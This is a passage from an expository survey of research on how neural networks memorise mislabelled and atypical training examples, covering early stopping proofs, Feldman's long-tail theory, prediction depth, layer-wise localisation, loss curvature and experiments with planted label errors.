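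Real networks differ from the linear model in at least two ways. Their features change during training, so a network may come to learn a feature shared by images it previously had to fit one by one. The learning rate can also change the order in which patterns are learned. In the linear model, a smaller rate lengthens all the fitting times by the same factor, so the order stays the same. But in Li, Wei and Ma's experiment with patches on CIFAR-10 images, changing the initial learning rate moved a pattern from first to last.

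### Proofs that early stopping resists wrong labels

If a model learns shared features first, stopping training early should keep it from fitting most wrong labels. Learning in that order would also explain why validation accuracy peaks partway through training on corrupted data. Li and colleagues proved that early stopping works for a particular kind of network and dataset.

In their dataset, the inputs form *K* tight clusters of roughly equal size. Every input lies within a small distance *ε* of its cluster's centre, and all the inputs in a cluster have the same true label. An adversary may then change up to a fraction *ρ* of the labels in each cluster. The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function, and gradient descent on the squared loss trains only the weights into that layer. The proof also requires:

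- a hidden layer large enough for the number of clusters, though its size need not grow with the number of examples
- cluster centres that the network can tell apart
- a small *ε*, with a limit that tightens as the number of clusters grows
- *ρ* of at most *δ*/8, where *δ* is the smallest gap between two class labels on a scale from −1 to 1

Under these conditions, the network very probably comes to predict the true label of every training input, including those with changed labels. The number of steps this takes depends on the clusters but not on the size of the dataset. With two classes at −1 and +1, the limit on *ρ* is 25% of each cluster. With ten evenly spaced classes, it is under 3%, partly because the proof puts all the classes on a single number line.

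The argument generalises the one for the linear model. True labels are constant within each cluster, so errors in predicting them fall along patterns with large eigenvalues, while the errors from a few scattered wrong labels fall mostly along patterns with small ones. Li and colleagues also proved that the weights must move a distance of at least roughly *δ*/*ε* to fit labels that differ by *δ* on two inputs a distance *ε* apart. In the example above, the weights move about 1 to fit 100 labels that agree, and about 20 if one of the labels is wrong.

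In an experiment on MNIST, researchers redrew half the training labels at random. A convolutional network trained on these labels and stopped early still predicted close to 100% of the true training labels. CIFAR-10 was harder. With 30% of labels redrawn, early stopping approximately separated the losses of images with clean labels from those of images with corrupted labels. With 50% redrawn, the losses overlapped, so an image's loss did not reliably show whether its label was correct.

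*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) proves a related result for the usual classification loss, −log *p*. The model is linear, and its inputs come from two clouds of points centred on opposite sides of the origin. With probability Δ, a random label replaces the true one, so on average a fraction Δ/2 of the labels are wrong. The theorem holds as the numbers of examples and features grow without limit, if the clouds have a small enough spread in each direction and the number of features lies between the number of correctly labelled examples and the total number of examples.

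With this loss, an example's influence on the weights depends on the gap between the probability the model gives to its label and 1. Suppose 80% of the labels are correct. At the start the model gives each class a probability of 0.5, so every example has the same influence, and the correct ones prevail by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Once the model gives every true class a probability of 0.8, each correct example has an influence of only 0.2 and each wrong one 0.8. The totals are now equal:

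correct labels: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

wrong labels: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

The effects of correctly labelled and mislabelled examples on training cancel along the feature they share. The model can then improve its fit only by using features that differ between examples, and with enough of these it can fit every wrong label. Liu and colleagues proved that the model goes through both stages, and observed the same sequence in a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. The network first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, then memorised their wrong labels.

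Their guarantee is weaker than the one for clustered data. It shows only that at some point during training the model predicts the true labels of mislabelled examples better than it did at the start, not that it predicts them all correctly.

Neither proof covers an example with no others like it. Li and colleagues assume balanced clusters in which most labels are correct, and Liu and colleagues assume two large clouds. If training stops early on a dataset with lone atypical examples, the model may fit neither those examples nor the wrong labels. The training method that Liu and colleagues propose could have the same problem. It adds a loss term that favours agreement with the model's earlier outputs. This counteracts wrong labels when the early predictions are right, but it could also make it harder for the network to fit a correctly labelled frog-like cat that it first classified as a frog.

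### What it costs not to memorise

Feldman calculated how much accuracy a learner loses by not fitting such examples. In the simplest version of his model, the data consist of *N* distinct subtypes, each with one correct label. Some subtypes are more common than others, and the learner doesn't know in advance which. The learner receives *n* examples and tries to predict the labels of new ones drawn from the same distribution.

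If all the labels are correct, the best strategy is to memorise every example and make the best available guess for subtypes that did not appear. For examples that appear once, Feldman proved that any other learner does worse by at least:

extra error ≥ *τ*₁ × expected number of once-seen examples whose labels it gets wrong

Here *τ*₁ is the expected frequency of a subtype, given that it appeared exactly once among *n* examples. If *α* is the unknown frequency of a subtype, and E is the average over its possible values:

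*τ*₁ = E[*α*²(1 − *α*)^(*n*−1)] / E[*α*(1 − *α*)^(*n*−1)]

A learner that mislabels a subtype makes a mistake every time that subtype comes up, so its error rate rises by the subtype's frequency. This frequency is unknown, but the learner can calculate the average for subtypes that appear once in the training data.

One of Feldman's own illustrations becomes concrete with 1,000 training examples. Half of all data come from 500 uncommon subtypes, and the other half from 500,000 extremely rare ones:

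| Subtypes | Frequency of each | Expected number seen exactly once | Share of future examples they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 uncommon | 1 in 1,000 | 184 | 18.4% |
| 500,000 extremely rare | 1 in 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% |

About 684 examples are each the only one of their subtype in the training set. Memorising them is very useful for the 184 uncommon ones but almost useless for the other 500. With two equally likely classes, a learner that guesses on all 684 instead of memorising them loses about 9 percentage points of accuracy.

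A learner given the true frequencies would need to memorise only the 184. Without them, its only information about each subtype is that it appeared once, so it has to memorise all 684.

Feldman also calculated the extra error for a more realistic long tail, a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subtype is half as frequent as the first, the third is one-third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are each the only one of their subtype. For ten balanced classes, the best possible error rate is about 15%, and failing to fit these lone examples adds about 7 percentage points.

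The benefit of memorising lone examples depends on having enough subtypes with frequencies of around 1 in *n*. If every subtype is either common enough to appear many times or so rare that it will hardly ever recur, there is almost no benefit. The theorem therefore shows that memorisation helps on datasets with a particular kind of tail, not on all datasets.

### Lone examples with wrong labels

Not fitting a lone example increases expected error. When some labels may be wrong, Feldman multiplies this increase by a margin, which is the probability that the given label is correct minus the probability of the most likely alternative. If a lone image's label is 70% likely to be correct and the most likely alternative is 20% likely, the margin is 0.5, so ignoring the label adds half as much expected error as it would if the label were certain.

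Suppose instead that an experimenter replaces 90% of all labels with random ones. When the label of a lone image is the only evidence of its class, that label is still slightly more likely to be correct than any other, so fitting it is still the best strategy. Many of the labels the learner memorises this way will be wrong, but it cannot identify them.

Late fitting can expose a likely labelling error only if other examples contradict the label, as they do when the example belongs to a well-represented subtype. In the linear model, the output for a wrongly labelled example in a group of 100 doesn't match the sign of its label until time 68, whereas the output for a lone wrongly labelled example is halfway to its target at time 0.7.

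### Harmless or necessary?

Real photographs almost never repeat exactly, so memorising one can help only if it changes the predictions for other photographs. A program that stored the training labels in a separate list, and used them only for exact copies of the training photographs, would fit every training example but be no more accurate on new images.

Feldman therefore assumes that when a learner fits an example, it tends to make the same prediction for other members of the subtype. He calls this coupling. The stronger it is, the more error on new data increases when the learner doesn't fit the example. He proved that coupling holds for certain linear classifiers when the data have many more dimensions than examples and the subtypes are nearly independent. Coupling also holds for nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the label of the most similar training example, if the subtypes are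 well separated. He argues by analogy with these methods that it holds for deep networks.

Coupling can be strong or weak in the linear model. If new members of the lone input's subtype share its large feature, of squared size 1, the model's output for them once it has fitted the lone input is 1/1.01, or 99% of the target. If they share only its small feature, of squared size 0.01, the output is about 1% of the target, and anything else in the input can easily outweigh it. In both cases the model fits the lone input equally well and at the same point in training. Either way it has memorised the label, because its output for the lone input would have been zero without training on it.

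The mislabelled group member shows a third possibility, in which memorising a wrong label does little harm to predictions for new members of the group. After the model has fitted all 100 labels, its output for a new member is still 0.98 in the right direction, because it has stored the wrong label almost entirely in the private feature, which no new input has.

A model can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predict well on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. Benign overfitting means that memorising does little harm, which is different from Feldman's claim that memorising is necessary for the best accuracy. He points out that, for the problems where researchers had proved that fitting every label is harmless, methods that don't fit every label do at least as well. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous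 Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, similarly note that regularisation can improve a model whose overfitting is benign, although the model then no longer fits every label.

The two accounts are compatible if they describe different examples. Wrong labels in common subtypes can be harmless to memorise, while lone examples with strong coupling are useful. In Feldman and Zhang's experiments on CIFAR-100, networks memorised about 18,000 images, but at most 1,015 of these clearly improved the prediction for a particular test image. This low count is consistent with the theory that memorising is necessary, because a subtype with a frequency of 1 in 50,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing in a test set of 10,000. Most of the useful images would therefore have had no test image of the same subtype to improve.

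How well the theory fits ordinary datasets remains uncertain. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* describes an information-theoretic proof that lone examples must be memorised, but says it is unclear whether such results extend beyond the settings where they were proved. Feldman's basic model also assumes that subtypes don't overlap, which leaves out ambiguous inputs. He expects the main argument to hold under some overlap, but didn't work out the general case.

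### Learning a rule and its exceptions together

Farné and colleagues asked whether a model has to lose accuracy on new data to memorise exceptions. They generated random inputs and labelled most of them using a hidden linear rule. They gave the remaining fraction *ε*, which they call facts, random labels. They then scored each model on applying the rule to new inputs and on recalling the facts.

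A linear model could not do well on both. With little regularisation it recalled more of the facts but applied the rule less accurately, and with more regularisation the reverse happened. Kernel methods, which predict from a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, could do both. In high dimensions, only two properties of the similarity function affect the result:

- *μ*₁², which measures how strongly similarity increases with the ordinary linear overlap between two inputs
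- *μ*⋆², the extra similarity that an input has only to itself

The second works much like the private feature in the linear model above. As long as it is above zero, a kernel method with almost no regularisation fits every fact. For the squared loss, Farné and colleagues found the exact ratio at which memorising all the facts costs nothing:

*μ*⋆² / *μ*₁² = π / (2(1 − *ε*)²) − 1

This is about 0.94 when 10% of the labels are random and about 1.45 when 20% are. If *μ*⋆² is too small, the method needs regularisation to learn the rule as well as it can, and then it forgets some facts. If *μ*⋆² is too large, the method recalls every fact but applies the rule less accurately.

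Memorising the facts adds no error compared with the best that any of these kernel methods can do with the squared loss. In one case with 10% random labels, that best error rate was 20.8%, while an ideal learner would have reached 20.1%. The gap becomes more serious with more data. For a fixed number of dimensions, 100 times as many examples would eventually cut the kernel methods' error by a factor of about 10, and the ideal learner's by about 100. Farné and colleagues leave open whether a neural network could match the ideal rate and still remember the facts.

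They also tried a version with CIFAR-10 photographs, in which cats and dogs had labels that followed the rule and 1,228 automobiles had random labels. They trained convolutional networks on 6,144 images, froze the learnt features, and refitted only the last layer with different amounts of regularisation. With random, untrained features, the model failed to reproduce a substantial share of the automobiles' labels at the setting that worked best on new cats and dogs. Features from a trained two-layer network reduced this conflict between generalising and memorising. With features from a trained four-layer network, the model reproduced every automobile's label at the best setting for new cats and dogs.

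This is good evidence that a network can store arbitrary labels without losing accuracy elsewhere, but the task made this easier because automobiles look nothing like cats or dogs, so their labels hardly conflict with the rule. A dog labelled "cat" among thousands of correctly labelled dogs would be a harder test. The study also doesn't test Feldman's claim that memorising an example helps with others like it, because recalling the facts was a goal in itself. It doesn't show whether the extra layers caused the better result, either.

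### When memorising hard examples makes a model less robust

Whether memorising helps also depends on which kind of accuracy is measured. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, studied adversarial training, which uses altered images. Standard accuracy is measured on unaltered test images, and robust accuracy is measured on test images with small alterations chosen to make the network fail.

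They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training, then removed 10,000 images from either end of the ranking:

| Training set | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Training on the hardest images improved accuracy on ordinary photographs but reduced it on altered ones. The timing also suggests that fitting the hard images harms robust accuracy. When the researchers cut the learning rate at epoch 100, the network began to fit altered versions of the hard images, and its robust test accuracy started to fall rapidly. Accuracy on the easy training images did not change at that point, and in ordinary training the same cut caused only a marginal fall in test accuracy.

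Lee and colleagues explain this with a simplified two-class model. Normal examples have one strong feature that survives the alterations and many weak ones that don't. Hard examples lack the strong feature. Instead, each has weak features and a "memorisation feature", which is strong during training but weak in new examples of the same kind. The researchers proved three consequences of adding more hard examples to adversarial training:

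- On normal examples, both standard and robust accuracy fall.
- On new hard examples, standard accuracy rises.
- On new hard examples, robust accuracy falls.

Much of this result follows from the assumption about the memorisation feature, so the experiments that test the assumption matter more than the proof. In one experiment, the researchers left the 5,000 hardest images out of adversarial training, and the network classified none of their altered versions correctly. When training included those images, its accuracy on the altered versions reached up to 100%. The network could still predict easy images fairly well without training on them.

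In another test, networks were trained on only the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest images. With ordinary training, the hard images gave a standard accuracy of 77.60%, almost as high as the 78.46% from the easy ones. A network could hardly have learnt so much from mostly wrong labels, so wrong labels can't be the main reason these images were hard. With adversarial training, the hard images gave a robust accuracy of only 8.68%, worse than guessing, compared with 39.56% for the easy ones. The hard images contain patterns that carry over to new photographs, but small alterations can destroy those patterns.

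Removing these images therefore discards useful information. Lee and colleagues did better by keeping them and softening their labels, so that the network no longer had to give the labelled class a probability close to 1. They softened the labels of harder images more. Robust accuracy rose to 54.03%, higher than with any training set in the table, while standard accuracy barely changed, at 87.13%.

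## What the layers of a trained network show about hard examples

Training histories and retraining experiments use only a network's final prediction for an image. To produce that prediction, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Researchers can compare the activations for different images to find the layer at which the network starts to group an image with others of its class.

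### Nearest neighbours at each layer

A nearest-neighbour probe finds the training images whose activations at one layer are most similar to those of a given image, and predicts the most common label among them. Baldock and colleagues used 30 neighbours and placed probes at the input, at points throughout the network and at the output. An image's prediction depth is the earliest of these points at which the probe and all later probes give the same prediction as the network's final one.

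Suppose a network with five hidden layers classifies an imaginary photograph of a dog in the snow as "dog":

| Probe | Most common label | Votes out of 30 | Same as final prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input pixels) | airplane | 11 | no |
| 1 | horse | 12 | no |
| 2 | dog | 13 | yes |
| 3 | horse | 14 | no |
| 4 | dog | 17 | yes |
| 5 | dog | 24 | yes |
| 6 (output) | dog | 30 | yes |

The depth is the number of the earliest probe from which the class stays the same through to the output. Probes 4, 5 and 6 all give "dog" but probe 3 doesn't, so the depth is 4. The match at probe 2 doesn't count, because probe 3 gives a different class. An image for which every probe matches, including the one on raw pixels, has a depth of 0.

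The definition uses the network's prediction, not the image's label, so an image can have a low depth and still be misclassified. Depth also depends on the type of probe. Baldock and colleagues tried logistic regression, which separates classes with flat boundaries, and found that it could separate the whole CIFAR-10 training set after the first layer, so it would have given almost every training image the same low depth.

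They trained 250 networks for each combination of three designs and four datasets, leaving out a random 10% of the images each time. Prediction depths were very similar across random seeds. The depths were also similar across designs, more so between two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and VGG-16) than between VGG-16 and a perceptron. Kwok and colleagues likewise found that some images' difficulty scores depend heavily on the network's design, while others hardly change.

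The training method can also change prediction depth. Baldock and colleagues trained networks to tell horses from deer with a loss that gives no further training signal once a prediction is correct, using a tiny learning rate and all the images at every step. These networks grouped the training images accurately only in their last layers. They were also less accurate, at 69.5% compared with 87.6% for ordinary training.

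### Deep in the network and late in training

Images with a high prediction depth also tend to have predictions that settle late in training. For VGG-16, Baldock and colleagues found correlations between the two of 0.70 on CIFAR-10, 0.77 on SVHN, 0.79 on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and 0.83 on CIFAR-100. These figures are for held-out images, so they concern when a prediction settled, whether or not it was right. They also report a similar relationship for training images.

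They also randomised 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment with flipped labels, early in training the network assigned many of the mislabelled images to their original class. Probes in the finished network showed the same order across its layers. Those in the early layers predicted the original class more often than the new label, and those nearer the output predicted the new label more often.

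Voting among neighbours can explain the first part of this sequence. Suppose all 30 neighbours of a mislabelled dog image are dogs. About 64% of them still have the label "dog" (including a few whose redrawn labels are right by chance), which gives "dog" about 19 votes and each other class about one. To fit the wrong label, later layers have to move the image away from these neighbours.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) extends prediction depth to language models. It defines prediction depth as the number of layers after which the model's top prediction stops changing, and tests it against how late in training the model learnt each example. But a model may not use more layers on problems that people find harder. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found no evidence of deeper computation on harder mathematics problems or on questions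 that needed more steps. Those problems are hard because of the reasoning they require, so we can't infer from this result how depth relates to wrong labels or rare examples.

### Four kinds of example

An image's depth can change a great deal depending on whether the network trained on it. With 250 networks and a tenth of the data left out each time, every image is missing from the training set of about 25 networks and present for about 225. Baldock and colleagues averaged its depth separately over the two groups and described four extremes. The sequences below are imaginary, but show how each extreme can arise in a network with probes numbered 0 to 6:

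| Image | When held out | When in the training set | Baldock and colleagues' name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small garden bird | "bird" throughout (depth 0) | "bird" throughout (depth 0) | Easy |
| Bird against a blue sky | "airplane" throughout (depth 0) | "airplane", then "bird" from probe 5 (depth 5) | Looks like a different class |
| Ostrich | "bird", then "deer" from probe 4 (depth 4) | "bird" throughout (depth 0) | Ambiguous unless the label is given |
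| Blurred or rare bird | unsettled until probe 5 (depth 5) | unsettled until probe 5 (depth 5) | Ambiguous |

The photograph of a bird in the sky is hard because it resembles airplanes in the early layers, and the network must separate it from them to fit its label. The ostrich is hard because it starts out among other birds, but later layers move it away from them unless the network has trained on it.

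It would be convenient if each extreme had its own cause, but they don't match up well:

- Wrong labels mostly fall under "looks like a different class", because the picture clearly belongs to a class other than the labelled one. Correctly labelled but misleading pictures, such as the bird in the sky, fall there too.
- Atypical examples can be any of the three hard kinds. The sky photograph, the ostrich and the rare bird all have correct labels.
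- Pictures that people would disagree about could fall under either of the two "ambiguous" headings. The last of these also includes corrupted images and rare subclasses.

A program that deleted everything that "looks like a different class" would therefore remove valid photographs of flying birds along with mislabelled images. Baldock and colleagues raise this as a fairness problem, since the rare groups in a dataset may be groups of people. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses prediction depth alongside disagreement between human annotators, which is evidence about ambiguity that doesn't depend on the network.

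The four kinds are extremes on a continuous scale. Baldock and colleagues studied the 100 CIFAR-10 images nearest to each extreme, and many other images lie in between.

ResNet-18's held-out predictions were right for 25% of the 100 images nearest to the ostrich's position, while a probe at the network's fourth layer was right for 98%. So the middle of the network can contain a correct grouping that later layers override.

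However, the researchers chose the images in a way that makes a large gain likely, so the result doesn't show that a middle-layer probe would beat the full network on images in general. A low depth in training means that an image's neighbours in the early layers already have the right label, which is what a middle-layer probe needs. Finding such images also requires networks trained on them with their labels, so the method can't pick them out among new, unlabelled photographs.

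### Do later layers do the memorising?

If wrong labels take over only near the output, the last layers may be memorising them, as Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*. They randomly permuted some of the labels in CIFAR-100, trained networks to fit nearly every example, and measured how easily flat boundaries could separate the classes at each layer.

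In the early layers, the mislabelled images were still grouped by their true class. In the later layers of VGG-16, the grouping changed abruptly to follow the random labels. The researchers then reset only the last convolutional layer to its weights from an earlier epoch, leaving the three layers after it unchanged. The network regained more than 90% of its best test accuracy during training.

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, came to a different conclusion. They gave wrong labels to 10% of the images in several datasets and ran three tests:

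1. They measured how strongly each group of images pulled on the weights of each layer. In a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the mislabelled 10% pulled about as hard as the other 90% put together, and in nearly the opposite direction. No layer stood out.
2. They returned one layer at a time to its weights from an earlier epoch. Networks fitted fewer than 20% of the wrong labels before epoch 30, but rewinding the last layers to before then had little effect on the wrong labels the finished network could predict. The layers that mattered most differed between network designs.
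3. They reset one layer to its starting weights, froze the others and retrained it on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again predicted nearly all the wrong labels.

The third test is the most convincing. The retrained layer had never been trained on the wrong labels, so the information needed to predict them must have been in the other layers. This also fits Feldman and Zhang's finding that retraining only the last layer misses almost all memorisation. (A failure in this test would prove little, because the retrained layer might simply have settled on a different solution.)

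The two studies partly answer different questions. An early layer could keep details that identify one photograph, and a late layer could use those details to produce the wrong label. The wrong grouping would first appear late in the network, and changing the late layer might undo it, even though that layer could not have memorised the label by itself. A high prediction depth shows that the wrong label wins the vote only in late layers, but the information the network needs to predict that label may be stored earlier.

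This doesn't fully reconcile the rewinding results, but the studies used different networks, datasets and amounts of label noise. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) notes that researchers still disagree about which layers memorise, and suggests that different set-ups and definitions may be why.

Studies agree more that a network's hidden layers can preserve the true class even when its output gives a wrong label. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on partly shuffled labels and built probes from their layers using the same labels. With one exception, at least one layer's probe classified test images much better than the network did. In the best case for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a probe was more than twice as accurate as the network.

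Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, found that in large networks, moderate label noise mainly degraded the last layer. The hidden layers were almost as informative as those of networks trained on clean labels.

### A few units per example

Maini and colleagues also looked for memorisation in individual units. For each image, they switched off the most important units one by one until the network's prediction changed. This took 5.1 units on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The units were spread over several layers, which were mostly the same for both groups.

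They then designed a network that kept memorisation in units of their choosing. Some units were always active, while others were active only when the network trained on particular images. After training on CIFAR-10, they switched off the image-specific units:

| Accuracy | All units | Without image-specific units |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the training set | 99.3% | 3.1% |
| Other training images | 99.9% | 90.8% |
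| Test images | 79.3% | 82.7% |

The network had stored nearly all the wrong labels in the image-specific units. But it also lost about 9% of the other training images, and most of these were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled in the original dataset. When Maini and colleagues repeated their layer tests on images with low C-scores, without adding any wrong labels, memorisation was again spread across layers.

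### Loss curvature around an image

A network that recognises an image only by its exact details should be sensitive to small changes in them. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured this with input loss curvature, which is how much the gradient of the loss changes when the image changes slightly:

curvature at *x* ∝ average over *v* of |∇*L*(*x* + *hv*) − ∇*L*(*x*)|²

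Here ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, *h* is a small step, and *v* is a random pattern that moves each pixel value up or down by the same amount. The method averages the result over all epochs, so it needs only one training run.

The scores had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores on CIFAR-100, and 0.72 on ImageNet. These figures are weaker evidence of agreement than correlations of the same size would be, because cosine similarity is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers. Two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 would score about 0.75. The actual scores are more skewed, which would lower that baseline but leave it well above zero.

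The test with deliberately wrong labels is stronger evidence. When Garg and colleagues changed 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels, a randomly chosen mislabelled image had higher curvature than a randomly chosen unchanged one 97.4% of the time. With 10% changed, the figure was 92.9%, and on CIFAR-100 it was 84.3%.

But high curvature has several causes. Among the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature in networks trained without weight decay, 36 were duplicates with conflicting labels, the same kind of image that had the highest forgetting counts in Toneva and colleagues' work. Other high-curvature images in the curvature study were rare examples of their class or showed more than one object.

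*Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, an example's memorisation has an upper limit that rises linearly with its curvature. An image could still have high curvature without being strongly memorised, because the proof gives no lower limit. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) used average curvature over the training set to track memorisation in models that generate images.

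### Loss curvature in the weights

Curvature can also describe how sharply the loss rises when the weights change instead of the image. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, point out that averaging this over many examples reverses the usual pattern. Suppose one direction of change in the weights has a curvature of 1 for each of 10,000 images, while another has a curvature of 100 for a single memorised image and 0 for the rest. The averages are:

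shared direction: 10,000 × 1 / 10,000 = 1

memorised direction: 1 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.01

The average loss is almost flat along the direction that matters most for the memorised image, for the same reason that shared features had large eigenvalues in the linear model and private features had small ones.

Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomised, then removed the low-curvature directions from parts of its first and last blocks:

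| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised labels predicted | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| True class predicted for the same images | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Validation accuracy | 67.0% | 71.7% |

The network recovered the true class for most of these images without further training. Editing the earliest and latest layers worked best, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only late layers memorise. However, the researchers needed to know which labels they had randomised in order to choose the layers.

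Similar edits can also remove rare but correct knowledge. Removing low-curvature directions from a language model with 7 billion weights reduced its accuracy by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives, which were among the least common facts tested. Accuracy on the most common kinds of fact changed by only a few points.

*Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports that while a network memorises wrong labels, those labels strengthen directions in its last layer that were previously weak or unused.

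Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept only the 45 or so highest-curvature directions in the first layer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed near its maximum, but the network gave the assigned label for fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, no number of directions separated the CIFAR-10 images from the noise in this way.

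Wrong labels on real photographs were harder to isolate. Bernstein and colleagues changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels and found that, in the first layer, mislabelled and correctly labelled images contributed in the same proportion to high-curvature and low-curvature directions. Keeping the top directions still favoured the correct labels somewhat. In the third-from-last layer, the two groups separated clearly when the researchers calculated curvature from correctly labelled images alone, which requires already knowing which labels are right. The separation was weaker when they included the mislabelled images.

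## Experiments in which the cause of difficulty is known

In an ordinary dataset, nobody knows for certain why a particular image is hard, so researchers create the difficulty themselves. They give some images wrong labels, make others rare, and record each change. Then they train a network, score every image, and check whether the scores separate the groups. Toneva and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 20% wrong labels, and Jiang and colleagues ran one with 25%. Neither test had a known group of rare images, so neither could show whether a measure confuses rare images with mislabelled ones.

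Three figures describe how well a measure finds wrong labels. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled, and recall is the share of mislabelled examples that the measure flags. The AUC is the chance that the measure ranks a randomly chosen mislabelled example as more suspect than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The approach is older than deep learning. Brodley and Friedl, in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011, first published in 1999), planted errors in five datasets. They swapped labels only between classes that people were likely to confuse, such as grassland and wooded grassland in a set of satellite measurements labelled by type of land cover. They trained three simple classifiers on three quarters of the data, used them to predict the labels of the remaining quarter, and repeated this for each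 quarter so that every record had three predictions. A majority filter discards a record if at least two of the three predictions differ from its label, and a consensus filter discards it only if all three do.

In one test, 435 of the 3,063 land-cover records had planted errors:

| Filter | Records discarded | Planted errors among them | Planted errors missed | Other records lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
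| Majority | 895 | 357 | 18% | 20% |
| Consensus | 446 | 253 | 42% | 7% |

Most of the records that the majority filter discarded still had their original labels, though some of those labels may have been wrong too. The filter still raised a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy from 76.5% to 85.0%, compared with 82.8% for the consensus filter, so keeping bad records did more harm here than discarding good ones. Brodley and Friedl warn that such filters can mistake an exception to a rule for an error, but they could not measure how often this happened because their data contained no known exceptions.

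### Rare images and wrong labels

D'souza and colleagues built versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 20% of the images were mislabelled, 20% were atypical and 60% were typical. During training, they ranked the images by the probability that the network gave to the assigned label.

Without augmentation, the mislabelled and atypical images had similar ranks, and the overlap grew until the ranking no longer separated them. Randomly flipping and cropping every image moved the atypical images up the ranking, while the mislabelled ones stayed at the bottom. A small overlap returned late in training, probably because the network had begun to memorise the wrong labels. Targeted augmentation, applied to all images for the first three epochs and then only to the 20% with the lowest probabilities, separated the two groups best and kept them apart until the end of training.

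This is probably because augmentation gives the network more to learn from an atypical image but doesn't resolve the conflict between a mislabelled image and its label. Cropping a picture of a burning forest gives the network another example of a forest. If a picture of a dog is labelled "truck", however, the crops still look like a dog, and the small details the network could use to memorise the label change from one epoch to the next.

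Better separation did not always mean better accuracy. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 72.1% without augmentation, 77.0% with standard augmentation and 85.4% with targeted augmentation. On CIFAR-100, it was 60.4% with standard augmentation but only 56.4% with targeted augmentation.

D'souza and colleagues used the 20% of images with the lowest C-scores as their atypical group. Jiang and colleagues had marked some of the lowest-scoring images as possibly mislabelled, so this group may contain label errors of its own. Even a perfect detector of wrong labels would then not fully separate the atypical group from the mislabelled one. But D'souza and colleagues planted wrong labels only among the remaining 80% of images, which made the task easier by leaving out images that are both atypical and newly mislabelled. Feldman's theory suggests that these are the hardest to identify.

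A second version of the dataset did not use C-scores. The researchers chose the "rare" images at random and included each one once, while typical images appeared twice. The results were similar, but an ordinary photograph without a duplicate is not rare in the way that a photograph of a burning forest is.

### Which examples does the network forget?

Another way to separate the groups is to stop training on them and record which labels the network loses first. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) divided the training set into two halves. They trained a network on the first half until it fitted every example, then continued on the second half alone:

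second-split forgetting time of (*x*, *y*) = earliest epoch on the second half from which the network never again predicts *y* for *x*

Suppose the first half of the training set contains a dog labelled "truck" and a burning forest labelled "forest". The second half contains thousands of correctly labelled dogs, and each step of training on them pushes the network towards classifying the mislabelled dog as a dog. The second half may contain no image that resembles the burning forest, in which case training on it doesn't push the network to change its prediction for that image.

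Maini and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of the images in each half and compared this measure with several records from ordinary training. These are the AUCs for finding the wrong labels:

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch when learnt for good | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Share of epochs correct | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Mean confidence | 0.947 | 0.860 |
| Number of forgetting events | 0.580 | 0.300 |
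| Second-split forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.958 | 0.926 |

Second-split forgetting did much better than the time of learning, but on each dataset at least one simple average from ordinary training did slightly better. The combination did best. The 0.300 for forgetting events means that mislabelled CIFAR-100 images usually had fewer such events than correctly labelled ones. Maini and colleagues suggest that the network learnt the wrong labels so late that it had little time to forget them. In Toneva and colleagues' longer runs, mislabelled images had the most forgetting events.

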